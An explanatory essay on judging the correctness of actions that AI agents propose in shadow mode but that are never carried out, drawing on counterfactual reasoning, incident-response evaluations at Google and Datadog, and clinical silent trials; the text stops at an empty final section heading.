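# Judging the correctness of AI actions that were proposed but never carried out

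## What it means for an untaken action to be correct

Before an organisation lets an AI agent act on its own, it often runs the agent in shadow mode. The agent receives real cases as they come in and records what it would do in each, while people go on making the decisions. Each record is a proposal, meaning an action that an AI system states it would take but that nobody carries out. Reviewers later judge which proposals were correct and use the verdicts to decide how much the agent may do unsupervised. Because the actions were never taken, the reviewers have to judge them without seeing their results.

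Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout software. Within minutes, a growing share of payments fail, and an alert goes to the on-call engineer. An AI agent in shadow mode receives the same alert and logs a proposal to roll back to the previous version. The engineer, who cannot see the proposal, restarts the servers and leaves the new version running. Twenty minutes later, errors have fallen to their usual level. Was the agent's proposal correct?

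Rollbacks and restarts are both ordinary actions in on-call work. Google's *On-Call* lists the duties of a shift as diagnosing, mitigating, fixing or escalating incidents. An incident is roughly any failure big enough to need an organised response. Mitigating it means reducing the damage, which engineers often do before they know the cause. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) recommends mitigating first because users would otherwise suffer until the investigation ended, and describes the rollback as probably the most common mitigation. A rollback is worth trying early because, according to *Adventures in SRE-land* (Newson, 2017), an account of a first serious incident on call at Google, most problems in running systems come from somebody changing something. A restart is cruder, since it stops the software and starts the same version again. This clears any bad state that had built up in memory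 but does not fix defects in the code.

### Who uses shadow mode, and why

Carmakers used the term "shadow mode" years before anyone applied it to AI agents. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, Tesla described running self-driving features in the background of customers' cars, without touching the controls, to compare them with how the drivers actually drove. Hospitals call the same practice a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients but clinicians do not see its output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* uses both "silent evaluation" and "shadow mode" for this stage. McCradden, who leads a project that is writing guidance for silent trials, would like to make them mandatory for medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for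 global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

For agents that can change things, the essential step is to stop their outputs from taking effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes a shadow mode that feeds the agent real inputs and blocks every external write and irreversible action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after tests on stored data and in simulators, and before a canary, which is a live trial on a small part of the system. In incident response, shadow mode is still partly a plan. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) suggests a pilot of two to four weeks alongside the operations team, with recommendations logged but not executed, but its own experiment covered only one simulated scenario.

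Judging actions that are proposed but never carried out is appealing because a wrong proposal does no damage, and because the cases are the ones the agent would face in use, in their real proportions, which a stored test set may not reproduce.

The vocabulary varies between companies. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for agents that work on software projects, uses "staged" for a mode that previews what the agent would do and "shadow evaluation" for letting the agent actually write to a disposable copy. Only the preview is shadow mode in the usual sense. The guide also tells teams to save each prediction at the moment of decision and never to reconstruct it from logs afterwards. That is sound advice for proposals too, because whoever reconstructs one may already know how the case ended.

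### One result for each action

Statisticians have a standard way of writing down what is missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set it out using a model credited to Donald Rubin, in which a case has one potential outcome for each action that someone could take in it. Let Y be the number of payments that fail in the 24 hours after the alert. The checkout incident then has at least three values of Y, namely Y(rollback), Y(restart) and Y(wait), the last for an engineer who does nothing. All of them belong to the same service on the same afternoon. The effect of rolling back, relative to restarting, is the difference

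Y(rollback) − Y(restart)

and a negative number means that the rollback would have saved some payments. The words "relative to" matter. Holland points out that a cause has an effect only in comparison with some other cause, so a rollback can be better than waiting and worse than restarting, and a reviewer who asks whether it "would have worked" has yet to say compared with what.

Once the engineer restarted the servers, Y(restart) became a fact. The other two values became counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened if someone had taken a different action in the same case. Nobody can observe two of these values for one case, so nobody can observe the difference between them. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook page *Problem of causal inference* gives a medical example in which a patient called Joyce lives four more years on the standard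 treatment but would have died after one year with the new surgery. The textbook's author can supply both numbers, but Joyce's doctors would have known only the first.

In the checkout incident the gap leaves room for quite different stories. Here are three:

| Action | What people saw | If the release leaks memory | If a passing network fault caused the errors | If the release changed the data format and the servers held stale data |
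|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back (the agent's proposal) | Nothing: nobody did it | Errors fall and stay down | Errors fall when the fault passes | Old version cannot read the new data; errors get worse |
| Restart (what the engineer did) | Errors fell after twenty minutes | Errors fall, then return as memory fills again | Errors fall when the fault passes | Errors fall and stay down |
| Wait | Nothing: nobody did it | Errors keep rising | Errors fall when the fault passes | Errors continue |

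Each story fits what the engineer saw at the twenty-minute mark. The rollback would have been the better choice in the memory-leak story, made no difference in the network story, and done harm in the data-format story.

The network story is more plausible than it may seem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sorted high-severity incidents at Microsoft by what ended them. Rollbacks ended 15.2% of them, and restarting or rebuilding a component ended 3.1%. In 19.7%, the service recovered by itself. These figures cover serious incidents of every origin in one company's AI services, so they do not give the odds for an error spike after a release. They also depend on engineers' tickets, which may well have credited a restart when the service just happened to recover after it. Even so, self-recovery is common enough that a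 drop in errors after a restart is not sufficient reason to credit the restart.

Holland gives the example of a light switch. A person who flicks the switch and sees the light come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The person is assuming that the light does not come on by itself, and would lose that confidence if it had been flickering all evening. Holland calls reasoning from such stability the scientific solution to the problem. It works well for equipment that behaves the same way every time. A large online service in the middle of an incident is less predictable, like the flickering light, although an engineer who finds the memory leak in the code can regain much of the confidence.

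### Four standards of correctness

"Correct" can mean that the proposal matches what the human did. By this standard the agent was wrong, since it proposed a rollback and the engineer chose a restart. The test is easy to run and can be very strict. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how Google scores the final output of its operations agents against records of what engineers did to end each incident. An answer counts only if it matches the exact parameters, such as which program and which version, so a general suggestion to "roll back" does not count. This rules out vague answers but does not measure whether the engineer chose well. If another engineer had been on shift and had chosen the rollback, the same proposal would have been judged correct.

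A reviewer may instead mean that the proposal was sound, or justified by the information available when the decision was due, however things turned out. Engineers already judge each other by a similar standard. Newson describes Google's post-incident reviews as blameless, on the presumption that people were "doing the best they could with the information they had at the time". In the checkout incident, the errors began minutes after a release. If nothing else had changed and the rollback tool worked, the proposal looks sound. If the release notes warned that the old version could not read the new data, the proposal was unsound, even if by luck a rollback would have done no harm. Reviewers applying this standard have to set aside what they learned later, which people do badly.

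Competent engineers can also disagree about what the information justified. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of 30 incidents, describes one similar to the checkout case. A release had set off a memory leak and then an outage. The responders noticed that the timing of the release fitted very well, but they could not see how it could have caused the fault, so they decided against a rollback and spent several hours on memory analysis. The release turned out to be responsible, in combination with an older defect, and the responders wished they had rolled it back, which "would have fixed it and given information about root cause". By Mace's reasoning, a rollback was the sound choice from the start because it does not require a full understanding of the fault. But the responders also had a reason to avoid one, since a rollback undoes everything in a release, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues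 warn that it can remove bug fixes and security patches that went in alongside the defect.

Most people would probably call an untaken action correct if it would have produced a good result. That result is Y(rollback), the empty cell in the table, so any verdict on it is an estimate. Rollbacks can go wrong. Mace writes that far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and find out otherwise during an outage. In one incident in *Failures and Fixes*, a rollback produced a combination of settings that nobody had tested together and that proved incompatible. Restarts can also disrupt users. Another team in the study had to restart its whole service, which cut off millions of connected users for a time.

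Even when someone carries out a rollback, the result can mislead. One responder in the study rightly suspected the latest release and began to roll it back. The old version also looked broken because bad data from the release was still in a cache, so the responder gave up. An observer at that moment would have recorded a failed rollback, although the remaining problem was the cache. A reviewer who applies this standard therefore needs to define what counts as a good outcome and by when it must occur. Counting failed payments after twenty minutes could favour a different action than counting them after a day.

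Finally, a proposal can be correct in the sense that it obeyed the rules on permitted actions, whatever would have happened if it had been carried out. Google's agents, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe them, must send every change through a control layer that checks for an open incident, looks for conflicting actions, enforces rate limits and performs a dry run, a command that reports what a change would alter without altering it. What is permitted depends on circumstances. Moving traffic away from a group of machines may carry little risk on a normal day but a lot during a regional peak, when the control layer can withdraw an agent's permission to act alone and send the action to a human for approval. If the shop in the example requires human approval for rollbacks, a proposal to roll back unattended breaks the rules, but a proposal to take the same technical step once the engineer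 agrees does not. Obeying the rules is a low standard, since a proposal to do nothing would usually meet it too.

A proposal can easily meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose the data-format story is true, nobody had written the change down, and the agent's proposal included a request for approval. Then the proposal was sound at the time and followed the rules, but it doesn't match the engineer's action and would have made the outage worse. If the memory-leak story is true instead, the proposal still doesn't match, but it would have worked better than the restart. A reviewer who reports only "correct" or "incorrect" leaves out most of this information, and two reviewers who agree on every fact can still disagree because they are using different standards.

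### Forecasts get an answer, actions do not

Much of shadow mode's good reputation comes from predictive systems, for which it works very well. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and forecasts which will need surgery for an obstruction. From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual while separate researchers recorded the forecasts. The study measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. The AUROC fell from 0.90 on the model's original data to 0.50, the score for guessing, on the new patients.

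The model's forecasts were bad in large part because the hospital now stored its image files in a different format. After the researchers converted the files and adjusted for the patients' age and the side of the affected kidney, the score rose to 0.85, and a retrained model scored 0.91 on another group of patients. Testing on the old data would not have exposed the problem, and the bad forecasts put no child at risk.

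The check was possible because each child's outcome eventually became known, regardless of what the model had predicted. Suppose instead that the model had proposed operating on a child that week and the surgeons had waited. The record would show how the child did after waiting, but not how the child would have done after an early operation. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It argues that scores such as the AUROC measure prediction and are disconnected from the effect of intervening, while a system that recommends treatments performs a causal task and needs causal methods.

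The line between forecasts and actions is a little blurred in practice. In the kidney study, a case counted as obstructed if the patient eventually had an operation for it. Surgeons decided whether to operate, so the forecasts were partly about what the surgeons would do. Actions can also change the outcome being forecast. If the shop's agent had predicted that errors would still be high in an hour, the restart may have made a good prediction look bad.

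An agent's log often contains claims of both kinds, and it is useful to separate them. "The new release leaks memory" is a diagnosis, which engineers can check the next day against the memory graphs. If the diagnosis is right, the rollback is more likely to have worked, but this still isn't certain, because the old version might have failed for other reasons.

### One verdict or an average

Holland's other way round the problem, the statistical solution, gives up on the single case. It replaces the effect on one unit with the average effect over many:

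average effect = average of Y(rollback) − average of Y(restart)

The average result of each action can be estimated from different incidents, so no single incident has to show both results. Suppose a company has 200 similar incidents and randomly assigns 100 to a rollback and 100 to a restart. Within half an hour, 80 of the rollback incidents recover, compared with 65 of the restart incidents. The estimated advantage of rolling back is therefore 15 percentage points, though chance differences between the two groups may have made it too high or too low.

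Those success rates are useful, but they don't determine what a rollback would have done on the afternoon of the checkout incident, or even how often the choice between a rollback and a restart matters. In every 100 incidents, rollbacks might fix 15 that restarts would not, and fail in none that restarts would fix. Or they might fix 35 that restarts would not, and fail in 20 that restarts would fix. In both cases, rollbacks fix 80 incidents and restarts fix 65. Without the coin, engineers choose their actions for reasons, so an estimate from ordinary logs has to allow for how likely they were to take each action in each situation. The estimate fails for situations where they never took the action in question.

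Whether a reviewer needs to judge the agent's proposals on average or one at a time depends on the decision. If the choice is between letting the agent handle rollbacks and leaving them to the engineers, an average over the agent's proposals is close to the right quantity, and a method that cannot judge any single proposal may be good enough. To learn from the checkout incident, or to find the one rollback in 200 that would have destroyed customer data, the reviewer has to examine the individual case. An agent that does slightly better than the engineers in 199 incidents and destroys customer data in the other one can still have a respectable average if the measure is the share of incidents that recover within half an hour.

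## Systems run in shadow mode and scored against what people did

The easiest way to judge a proposal is to check whether it matches what the human did. This needs no reviewer and no test system. The result is a match rate, the share of cases in which the two actions are the same. Google scores its operations agents partly this way, and some hospital silent trials are closer to this method than they appear.

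### Google's answer key

Before scoring the system, someone has to establish what the engineers did, which can be hard after a large incident. Engineers leave traces in chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, but a timeline pieced together by hand is often incomplete. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an AI system at Google, the IRM-Analyzer, that uses these traces to reconstruct the response step by step, including the actions the engineers took, the tools they used and the explanations they considered.

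Google sorts the resulting labels into three grades. Bronze labels come from software that applies rules of thumb. Silver labels also come from software, but Google calibrates them against expert-checked labels and sets a minimum quality for them. Human experts verify the gold labels. Google draws incidents for manual review from different categories to keep the gold set varied.

The grades matter because wrong labels distort the agent's score. Google separates the agent's observed precision, the share of its proposals that agree with the labels, from its true precision, the share that are correct. Suppose an agent names the real mitigation in 90 of 100 incidents, and 20% of the bronze labels are wrong. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, and the agent never gives the same wrong answer as the label, it will match only about 72 of the labels (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72)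 and will look worse than it is. But if the agent and the labelling software misread the same chat messages in the same way, they will agree on wrong answers, and the agent can look better than it is. Running the agent on incidents that have both bronze and gold labels shows whether the bronze labels make its precision look too high or too low. Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish neither the gap between observed and true precision nor a match rate for their agents.

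Every night, Google runs its agents on a rolling set of recent incidents. The incidents are already over, so this is a replay, but as in shadow mode, nobody carries out the agents' proposals. A second language model grades the agent's reasoning, investigation and tool use against the gold record. A fixed rule then checks the final mitigation for an exact match.

These scores help determine what the agents may do. AI Operator, the agent that responds first to alerts, already acts alone in minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. Google's agents gain autonomy only in specific, well-bounded scenarios, and only after sustained and statistically significant success against the gold data. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the gold data as "ideal human responses", but at least some of it records the responses engineers applied, which are not always ideal.

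### Labels that the machine helps to write

Writing gold labels by hand is tedious, so Google partly automates it. When the on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests, in exact terms, which mitigations the team applied. The engineer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion, and the answer becomes a gold label.

This could lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report no check for it. The risk is probably small for the basic facts, since the engineer has just handled the incident and would notice a suggestion that turned a restart into a rollback. It is greater for the details, which the exact-match rule depends on. A tired engineer may well accept a suggestion that has the right action but the wrong version number. The risk is also greater when an incident had several mitigations. If a team restarted the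 servers, moved traffic and reverted a setting within ten minutes, the engineer may not know which of these ended the incident and may simply accept the ready-made list.

Anchoring would tend to inflate the agent's score if similar models, reading the same data, wrote both the suggestions and the proposals. Google could test for this by hiding the suggestions in a random tenth of incidents and asking engineers to write down the mitigation themselves. If the agent's proposals matched the engineers' labels clearly more often when suggestions were shown, that would be a sign of anchoring, though it could also mean that unaided engineers leave out details.

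The monitoring company Datadog has handed more of the labelling to the agent being tested. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes how the company tests Bits Investigation, an agent that looks for the causes of incidents. Each test consists of a root cause, which the agent does not see, and a snapshot of the signals available at the time. Datadog's engineers wrote the first labels by hand from the company's own alerts. Later the company began to build labels from customers' feedback on the agent's investigations, which produced labels about ten times as fast. It then had the agent itself turn the feedback into a full causal account, from the alert to the root cause. The time needed to validate a label fell by more than 95% in a week. People now mostly check and refine what the agent has written, and the company has been reducing that work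 too, by reserving human review for labels whose confidence scores fall below a threshold.

So the agent helps write the answers that Datadog will test it against. Customer feedback limits the errors in those answers, because a customer who knows that a full disk caused the outage can say so. But feedback is sometimes vague, and if the agent fills the gap with a plausible mistake, a later version that finds the real cause will be scored lower for it. Barton mentions studies that compared the agent's labels with human judgement but doesn't give their results.

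Datadog's labels also cover causes, not actions. This makes the labels easier to check, but a correct diagnosis doesn't determine what the agent should do.

A replay can also be easier than live shadow mode, where the agent automatically sees unrelated signals too. Datadog's early snapshots contained only the signals connected with the root cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. When the company added unrelated services and background errors, the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The company also temporarily lost 35% of its labels because it had to discard many of the narrow ones and could not recover expired telemetry.

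### When similar wording counts as a match

Public incident reports describe mitigations in ordinary prose, so researchers who use them have to compare texts. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, of which 832 included a mitigation. They removed sentences that gave away the answer, showed eight language models the title and a short summary of each incident, and asked for the root cause and the mitigation. They scored each answer by how closely it resembled the engineers' account. Three of their four measures are based on shared words and phrases. The fourth, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context.

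An answer can score well on these measures and still be useless. In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The engineers switched off attachments and rolled back a change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model's answer was to identify the root cause, implement a fix, keep users informed and hold a review afterwards. That answer would fit almost any incident, but it received a high score, partly because it shared common terms and stock phrases with the real account.

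Tran and colleagues also checked 375 predicted mitigations by hand, covering 25 incidents for each combination of the five systems and three models. They judged 97 (26%) correct, and only eight matched the recorded mitigation precisely. GPT-4.1 got 49 of its 125 right, while Qwen3-32B got 28. Yet the two models looked about equally good by BERTScore, with averages across the full dataset within one point of each other on each of the five systems.

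In the hand check, annotators still compared each answer with the recorded mitigation, so a different action that would have ended the outage counted as wrong. The low scores are also weak evidence of what current agents can do, because the newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.2 and the models saw a short description of each incident without logs or measurements.

Google's exact-match rule prevents vague answers from scoring well, but it can also reject good proposals. If the engineer rolled back to version 42 and the agent proposed version 41, the proposal fails, even if both versions would have worked.

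### How far a match rate can be from the success rate

A match rate can mislead even when the records are perfect and the matching rule is sensible. Suppose a company runs an agent in shadow mode through 1,000 incidents. The agent's proposal matches the engineer's action in 600 of them, and the action worked in 540 of those. The company knows how the 600 matching proposals would have turned out because the engineer took the same action, as long as the timing was also about the same.

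In the other 400 incidents, the agent proposed something else. Say that 240 of these proposals would have worked, a number the company has no way to observe. Then the agent's true success rate is

(540 + 240) / 1,000 = 78%

while its match rate is 60%. Here the match rate is too low, but it can also be too high. If only 400 of the matched actions had worked and only 20 of the other proposals would have, the match rate would still be 60% and the success rate would be 42%.

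More generally,

success rate = m × a + (1 − m) × b

where m is the match rate, a is the share of matched proposals that worked, and b is the share of mismatched proposals that would have worked. The company's records contain m and a. Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, the records alone place the agent's success rate between 54%, if every mismatched proposal would have failed, and 94%, if every one would have worked. The width of this range is simply the share of mismatches. It is tempting to narrow it by assuming that b equals a, which gives a success rate of 90%. That is probably too generous, because engineers and agents are likely to agree most often in easy incidents, where one action is obvious and usually works.

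To decide whether the agent is better than the engineers, the company also needs to know how often the engineers' actions worked in the 400 incidents where the two disagreed. Say they worked in 220. The table adds another agent, which has learned to predict exactly what the engineers will do.

| | Engineers | Agent | Agent that copies the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in the 600 incidents where agent and engineers agreed | 540 | 540 | 540 |
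| Successes in the other 400 | 220 | 240 | 220 |
| Success rate | 76% | 78% | 76% |
| Match rate | – | 60% | 100% |

The copying agent gets a perfect score and repeats all 240 of the engineers' failures. A company that chose between the agents by match rate would pick the worse one. A match rate can't show that an agent is better than the people it learned from, because the agent loses a point each time it improves on an engineer's mistake.

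The company could score the agents on only the 760 incidents in which the engineers' action worked. The original agent would then match 540 of 760, or 71%, and would no longer lose points for proposing something different from an action that failed. But this leaves out the other 240 incidents, where a better agent would be most useful.

### Proposals with several steps

Many incidents take more than one action to resolve. After AI Operator carries out a mitigation, it waits for a set period, then checks whether the alert has cleared. If the incident continues, the agent investigates again and makes a new plan.

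In shadow mode, this loop breaks after the first step. In the checkout incident, the agent might have planned to roll back the release and, if errors continued, clear the cache. The engineer restarted the servers instead. From then on, the agent observed a system with restarted servers and the new release, so the situation in which it would have considered clearing the cache never arose. Whether clearing the cache would have been right depends on what the rollback would have done, so any error in judging the first step carries over to the second.

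The company could ask the agent for a new proposal after every human action. This produces more comparisons, each about a situation that really occurred. However, the engineer's actions determine each new situation, so the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes. An agent that does well in this test could still do badly alone if its first action left the system in a state that engineers rarely produce.

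Requiring the whole sequence to match is very strict. If an agent has an 80% chance of matching each step, independently of the others, it matches all of a five-step response only 33% of the time. Some of the mismatches will be trivial, such as two harmless actions in the opposite order.

Investigations are easier to replay than actions. Reading a log or a memory graph doesn't change the system, so Datadog can let its agent follow a long and unusual line of inquiry through a snapshot, provided the snapshot contains the data the agent requests. Testing a sequence of changes requires something that responds to them, such as a replica or a simulator. This is a problem for Google's autonomy levels, because the step to full autonomy depends on the agent's ability to handle incidents over several actions, which comparison with human records tests poorly.

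### Silent trials in hospitals

Medicine has more published experience of running AI silently. In the kidney study of 2022, the model's AUROC fell to the level of guessing on new patients and recovered to 0.91 after fixes. Kwong and colleagues chose a cut-off for deciding which kidneys to flag. At that cut-off, the model flagged every kidney in the first silent trial, obstructed or not. In the second trial, after the fixes, it flagged 97% of the obstructed kidneys but also 46% of the unobstructed ones.

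Kwong and colleagues scored their model against whether the patient eventually had surgery, which they acknowledge can depend on the family's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and the guidelines in force. If the model correctly spotted an obstruction that the surgeons decided to leave alone, the study would have counted this as an error. In that respect its score, like a match rate, measured agreement with what people did.

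Researchers have not agreed on how to run silent trials. A scoping review (a survey of existing research) announced by Adelaide University in February 2026, with Lana Tikhomirov as corresponding author, found huge variation in how the trials are run and what they measure. Some trials concentrated on measures of no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, including silent ones, and describes the evidence from this stage as "conceptually unsettled".

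A silent run may reveal little about correctness when nobody establishes the right answers. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system in shadow mode at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. The system looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals wanted to know which of these should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. In June and July 2024, the system processed 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. The study did not establish which of these patients had lung cancer. It assumed that 1% of them (138 people) did, and measured the system's ability to detect cancer on a separate set of 1,282 X-rays from patients with confirmed cancer.

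| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Share of known cancers flagged | Share of shadow-mode X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 (the final choice) | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The shadow run supplied the last column, which is valuable because a hospital needs to know whether the system will push a tenth or a third of its X-rays to the front. The study's other figures for ordinary patients combine that column with the assumed 1% cancer rate. The estimate that the final configuration would correctly leave 79% of cancer-free patients in the normal queue is fairly reliable, because it hardly changes if the true rate is 0.5% or 2%. The estimate that the system would miss only six cancers among the 13,802 is less reliable, because it rises to about 11 if the true rate is 2%.

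Bramley and colleagues also excluded cancers for which the original X-ray report described no abnormality, reasoning that faster reporting would not have helped those patients. The 95.9% is therefore the share flagged among cancers where a human had already noticed something, and does not measure how well the system finds cancers that people overlook. At least one author is affiliated with Annalise.ai, which makes the system.

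### Hidden alerts in the comparison group

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. A language model checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red response. Red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the others, the tool ran in shadow mode, logging the alerts they would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the research and co-wrote the paper.

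The hidden alerts first helped Penda see that clinicians were not using the tool. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red response unresolved, so the visible warnings were making little difference. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable and coached its clinicians. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not. Without the hidden alerts for comparison, Penda could not have ruled out a change in the patients or the software as the cause of the fall.

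Shadow mode also made it possible to compare visits in which the tool had a serious objection, because researchers could use the hidden alerts to identify those visits in the group without the tool. According to independent doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors overall and 31.5% fewer in visits with at least one red response about the diagnosis. The second comparison is less reliable than the first. Clinicians with the tool learned to avoid triggering red responses, and the share of their visits with an initial red response fell from 45% to 35%, so the visits that still triggered one may have been unusual.

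The study also checked the alerts against the independent doctors' ratings, not only the clinician's own choice. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's final response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The pattern for diagnosis was similar, but for the choice of medical tests the error rate was about 30% for all three colours. However, two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed.

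Penda also used the hidden alerts when it reviewed safety incidents. It received five safety reports about patients in the group without the tool, and in three of these cases it found hidden red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of the three concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died. The tool had raised several alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. This kind of review is the closest a silent run comes to judging an untaken action in a single case, but the judgment is still an estimate, because Penda's reviewers knew how the case had ended and nobody knows whether the examination would have saved the patient.

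Advice that doctors rate as better may also fail to change what happens to patients. A later randomised trial of the tool, with more than 9,600 patients, found better clinical decisions but no significant change in short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. ReachMD gives the treatment failure rates as 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Because failures were so rare, the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm, and it did not measure long-term effects. The result is still a reason for caution about treating expert approval as a substitute for results in patients.

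### What matching is good for

Matching is faster than asking experts and easier to repeat, because a company that has the records can score a new version of its agent overnight and rerun the test whenever it likes. Datadog learned the value of this when it added a feature that told its agent the name of the affected service. The feature worked in a handful of test cases but made unrelated investigations worse, and the company noticed only when failures became widespread internally. It now runs the agent on tens of thousands of scenarios every week. An imperfect answer key is often good enough to show whether today's version is worse than yesterday's, because both are scored against the same key.

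Human actions also reflect knowledge that nobody has written down. An engineer may avoid a rollback because another team is mid-migration or the last rollback went badly. A reviewer who reads the proposal months later might not know this, but the record of what the engineer did reflects it. Matching proposals against human actions is most informative for routine incidents with few sensible actions, where the engineers are usually right. It is least informative for unusual incidents and for testing any claim that the agent is better than the engineers.

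Many companies seem willing to let automated evaluation of some kind decide whether an AI agent can change live systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat. In August, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone, or were working to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. The samples are not closely comparable. They were separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, and people with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the 140 respondents in August. The figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the August group does not explain the drop. But 19 percentage points is a lot for company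 policy to move in a month, and other differences between the groups may account for some of the change.

The August survey also suggests why some companies keep a human check. Of the respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that at least once in the past year, an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

A company can use the match rate to decide what reviewers should examine, rather than rely on it alone. In the example of 1,000 incidents, the 400 mismatches are the obvious place to start, because the records contain no result for those proposals. The 600 matches are worth reviewing too, because the action that the agent and the engineer both chose failed in 60 of them.

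## How well reviewers judge a change by reading it

When the agent's proposal differs from what the engineer did, the company has no record of how the proposal would have turned out. It can ask someone to read the proposal and judge whether it was right. Experienced engineers can often tell a sensible change from a foolish one, but the company also needs to know how often they are right about changes they never see running.

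To test its reviewers directly, a company could collect a few hundred proposals from an agent and record the reviewers' verdicts. It would then carry out every proposal, including the rejected ones, and compare the results with the verdicts. Nobody appears to have published such a test for infrastructure changes proposed by agents, probably because few companies would run a change that their own engineers had called dangerous. A company that runs only the approved proposals learns how often approval was a mistake, but not how many good proposals its reviewers rejected.

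These two errors can hide each other. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposals would work, and that reviewers approve 72 of those 80 along with 8 of the 20 that would fail. They have approved 80 proposals, so their approval rate is exactly the agent's true success rate, even though 16 of their verdicts are wrong. In general,

approval rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of proposals that would work, s is the share of working proposals that reviewers approve, and f is the share of failing proposals that they approve. In the example, p is 0.8, s is 0.9 and f is 0.4. A company that knew s and f could work back from the approval rate to p. For agents' infrastructure changes nobody has measured either, so the best available evidence comes from neighbouring kinds of work.

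### Engineers rating fixes for their own incidents

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, trained several models on past incidents at Microsoft. The models then suggested causes and mitigations for new incidents, using only the title and the summary written when each incident was opened. To evaluate the suggestions, the researchers chose 50 incidents from the previous two months and contacted the engineers who had resolved them, 25 of whom responded.

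Each engineer saw up to five suggestions from each of four OpenAI models, picked the most relevant one from each model, and scored it from 1 to 5 for correctness. Correct meant helpful and relevant compared with the actual cause or fix. For mitigations, the best model averaged 3.16 and the two weakest OpenAI models averaged 2.28. Two older models, which offered one suggestion each, averaged 1.6 and 1.52. Counting only the best-scoring OpenAI model for each incident raises the average to 4.04. That figure overstates the models' performance, because an agent in shadow mode makes one proposal, not up to twenty from which someone can pick the best.

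These models are obsolete, but the weakness in the study's design still matters. The engineers already knew how the incident had ended and were comparing each suggestion with their own fix. As in other comparisons with recorded fixes, a good alternative could therefore score badly and a vague answer could score well. In one incident, the recorded mitigation was that the database team had dealt with an upstream problem in one region. The model's answer was that the team had restarted the service. Ahmed and colleagues cite this suggestion as relevant and valuable, although the recorded fix does not mention a restart. The suggestion named the right team, but a reader can't tell from it whether a restart would have helped.

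It made sense to ask the people who had handled the incidents, because Ahmed and colleagues found that even experts struggle to evaluate incidents they were not involved in. But some of the engineers could not clearly remember their own incidents after two months. This makes it hard to choose a reviewer for shadow mode. The engineer who handled the incident knows the system but also knows the outcome, which distorts judgement. An outside reviewer can be kept from learning the outcome but will lack much of the context.

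A more recent study, *Diviner* (2026), compares an agent's work with the record more carefully. The agent, also called Diviner, investigates incidents in a large computing infrastructure and leaves the mitigation to engineers. After each incident, a language model scores the investigation against records that the responders have reviewed. To check the model's grading, two specialists independently scored a sample without seeing the model's scores. The agent identified the exact cause in 45% of the scored investigations and pointed in a useful direction in 60%.

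The grading also covers whether the agent's claims follow from the evidence it cited, so a lucky guess does not get full marks. This is close to judging whether a proposal was sound at the time. But the agent's answers are diagnoses rather than proposed actions, and the study leaves out incidents without a reliable record, which may well be the ones reviewers find hardest. We can't get s or f for actions from either study, because nobody carried out the suggestions.

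### What maintainers accept

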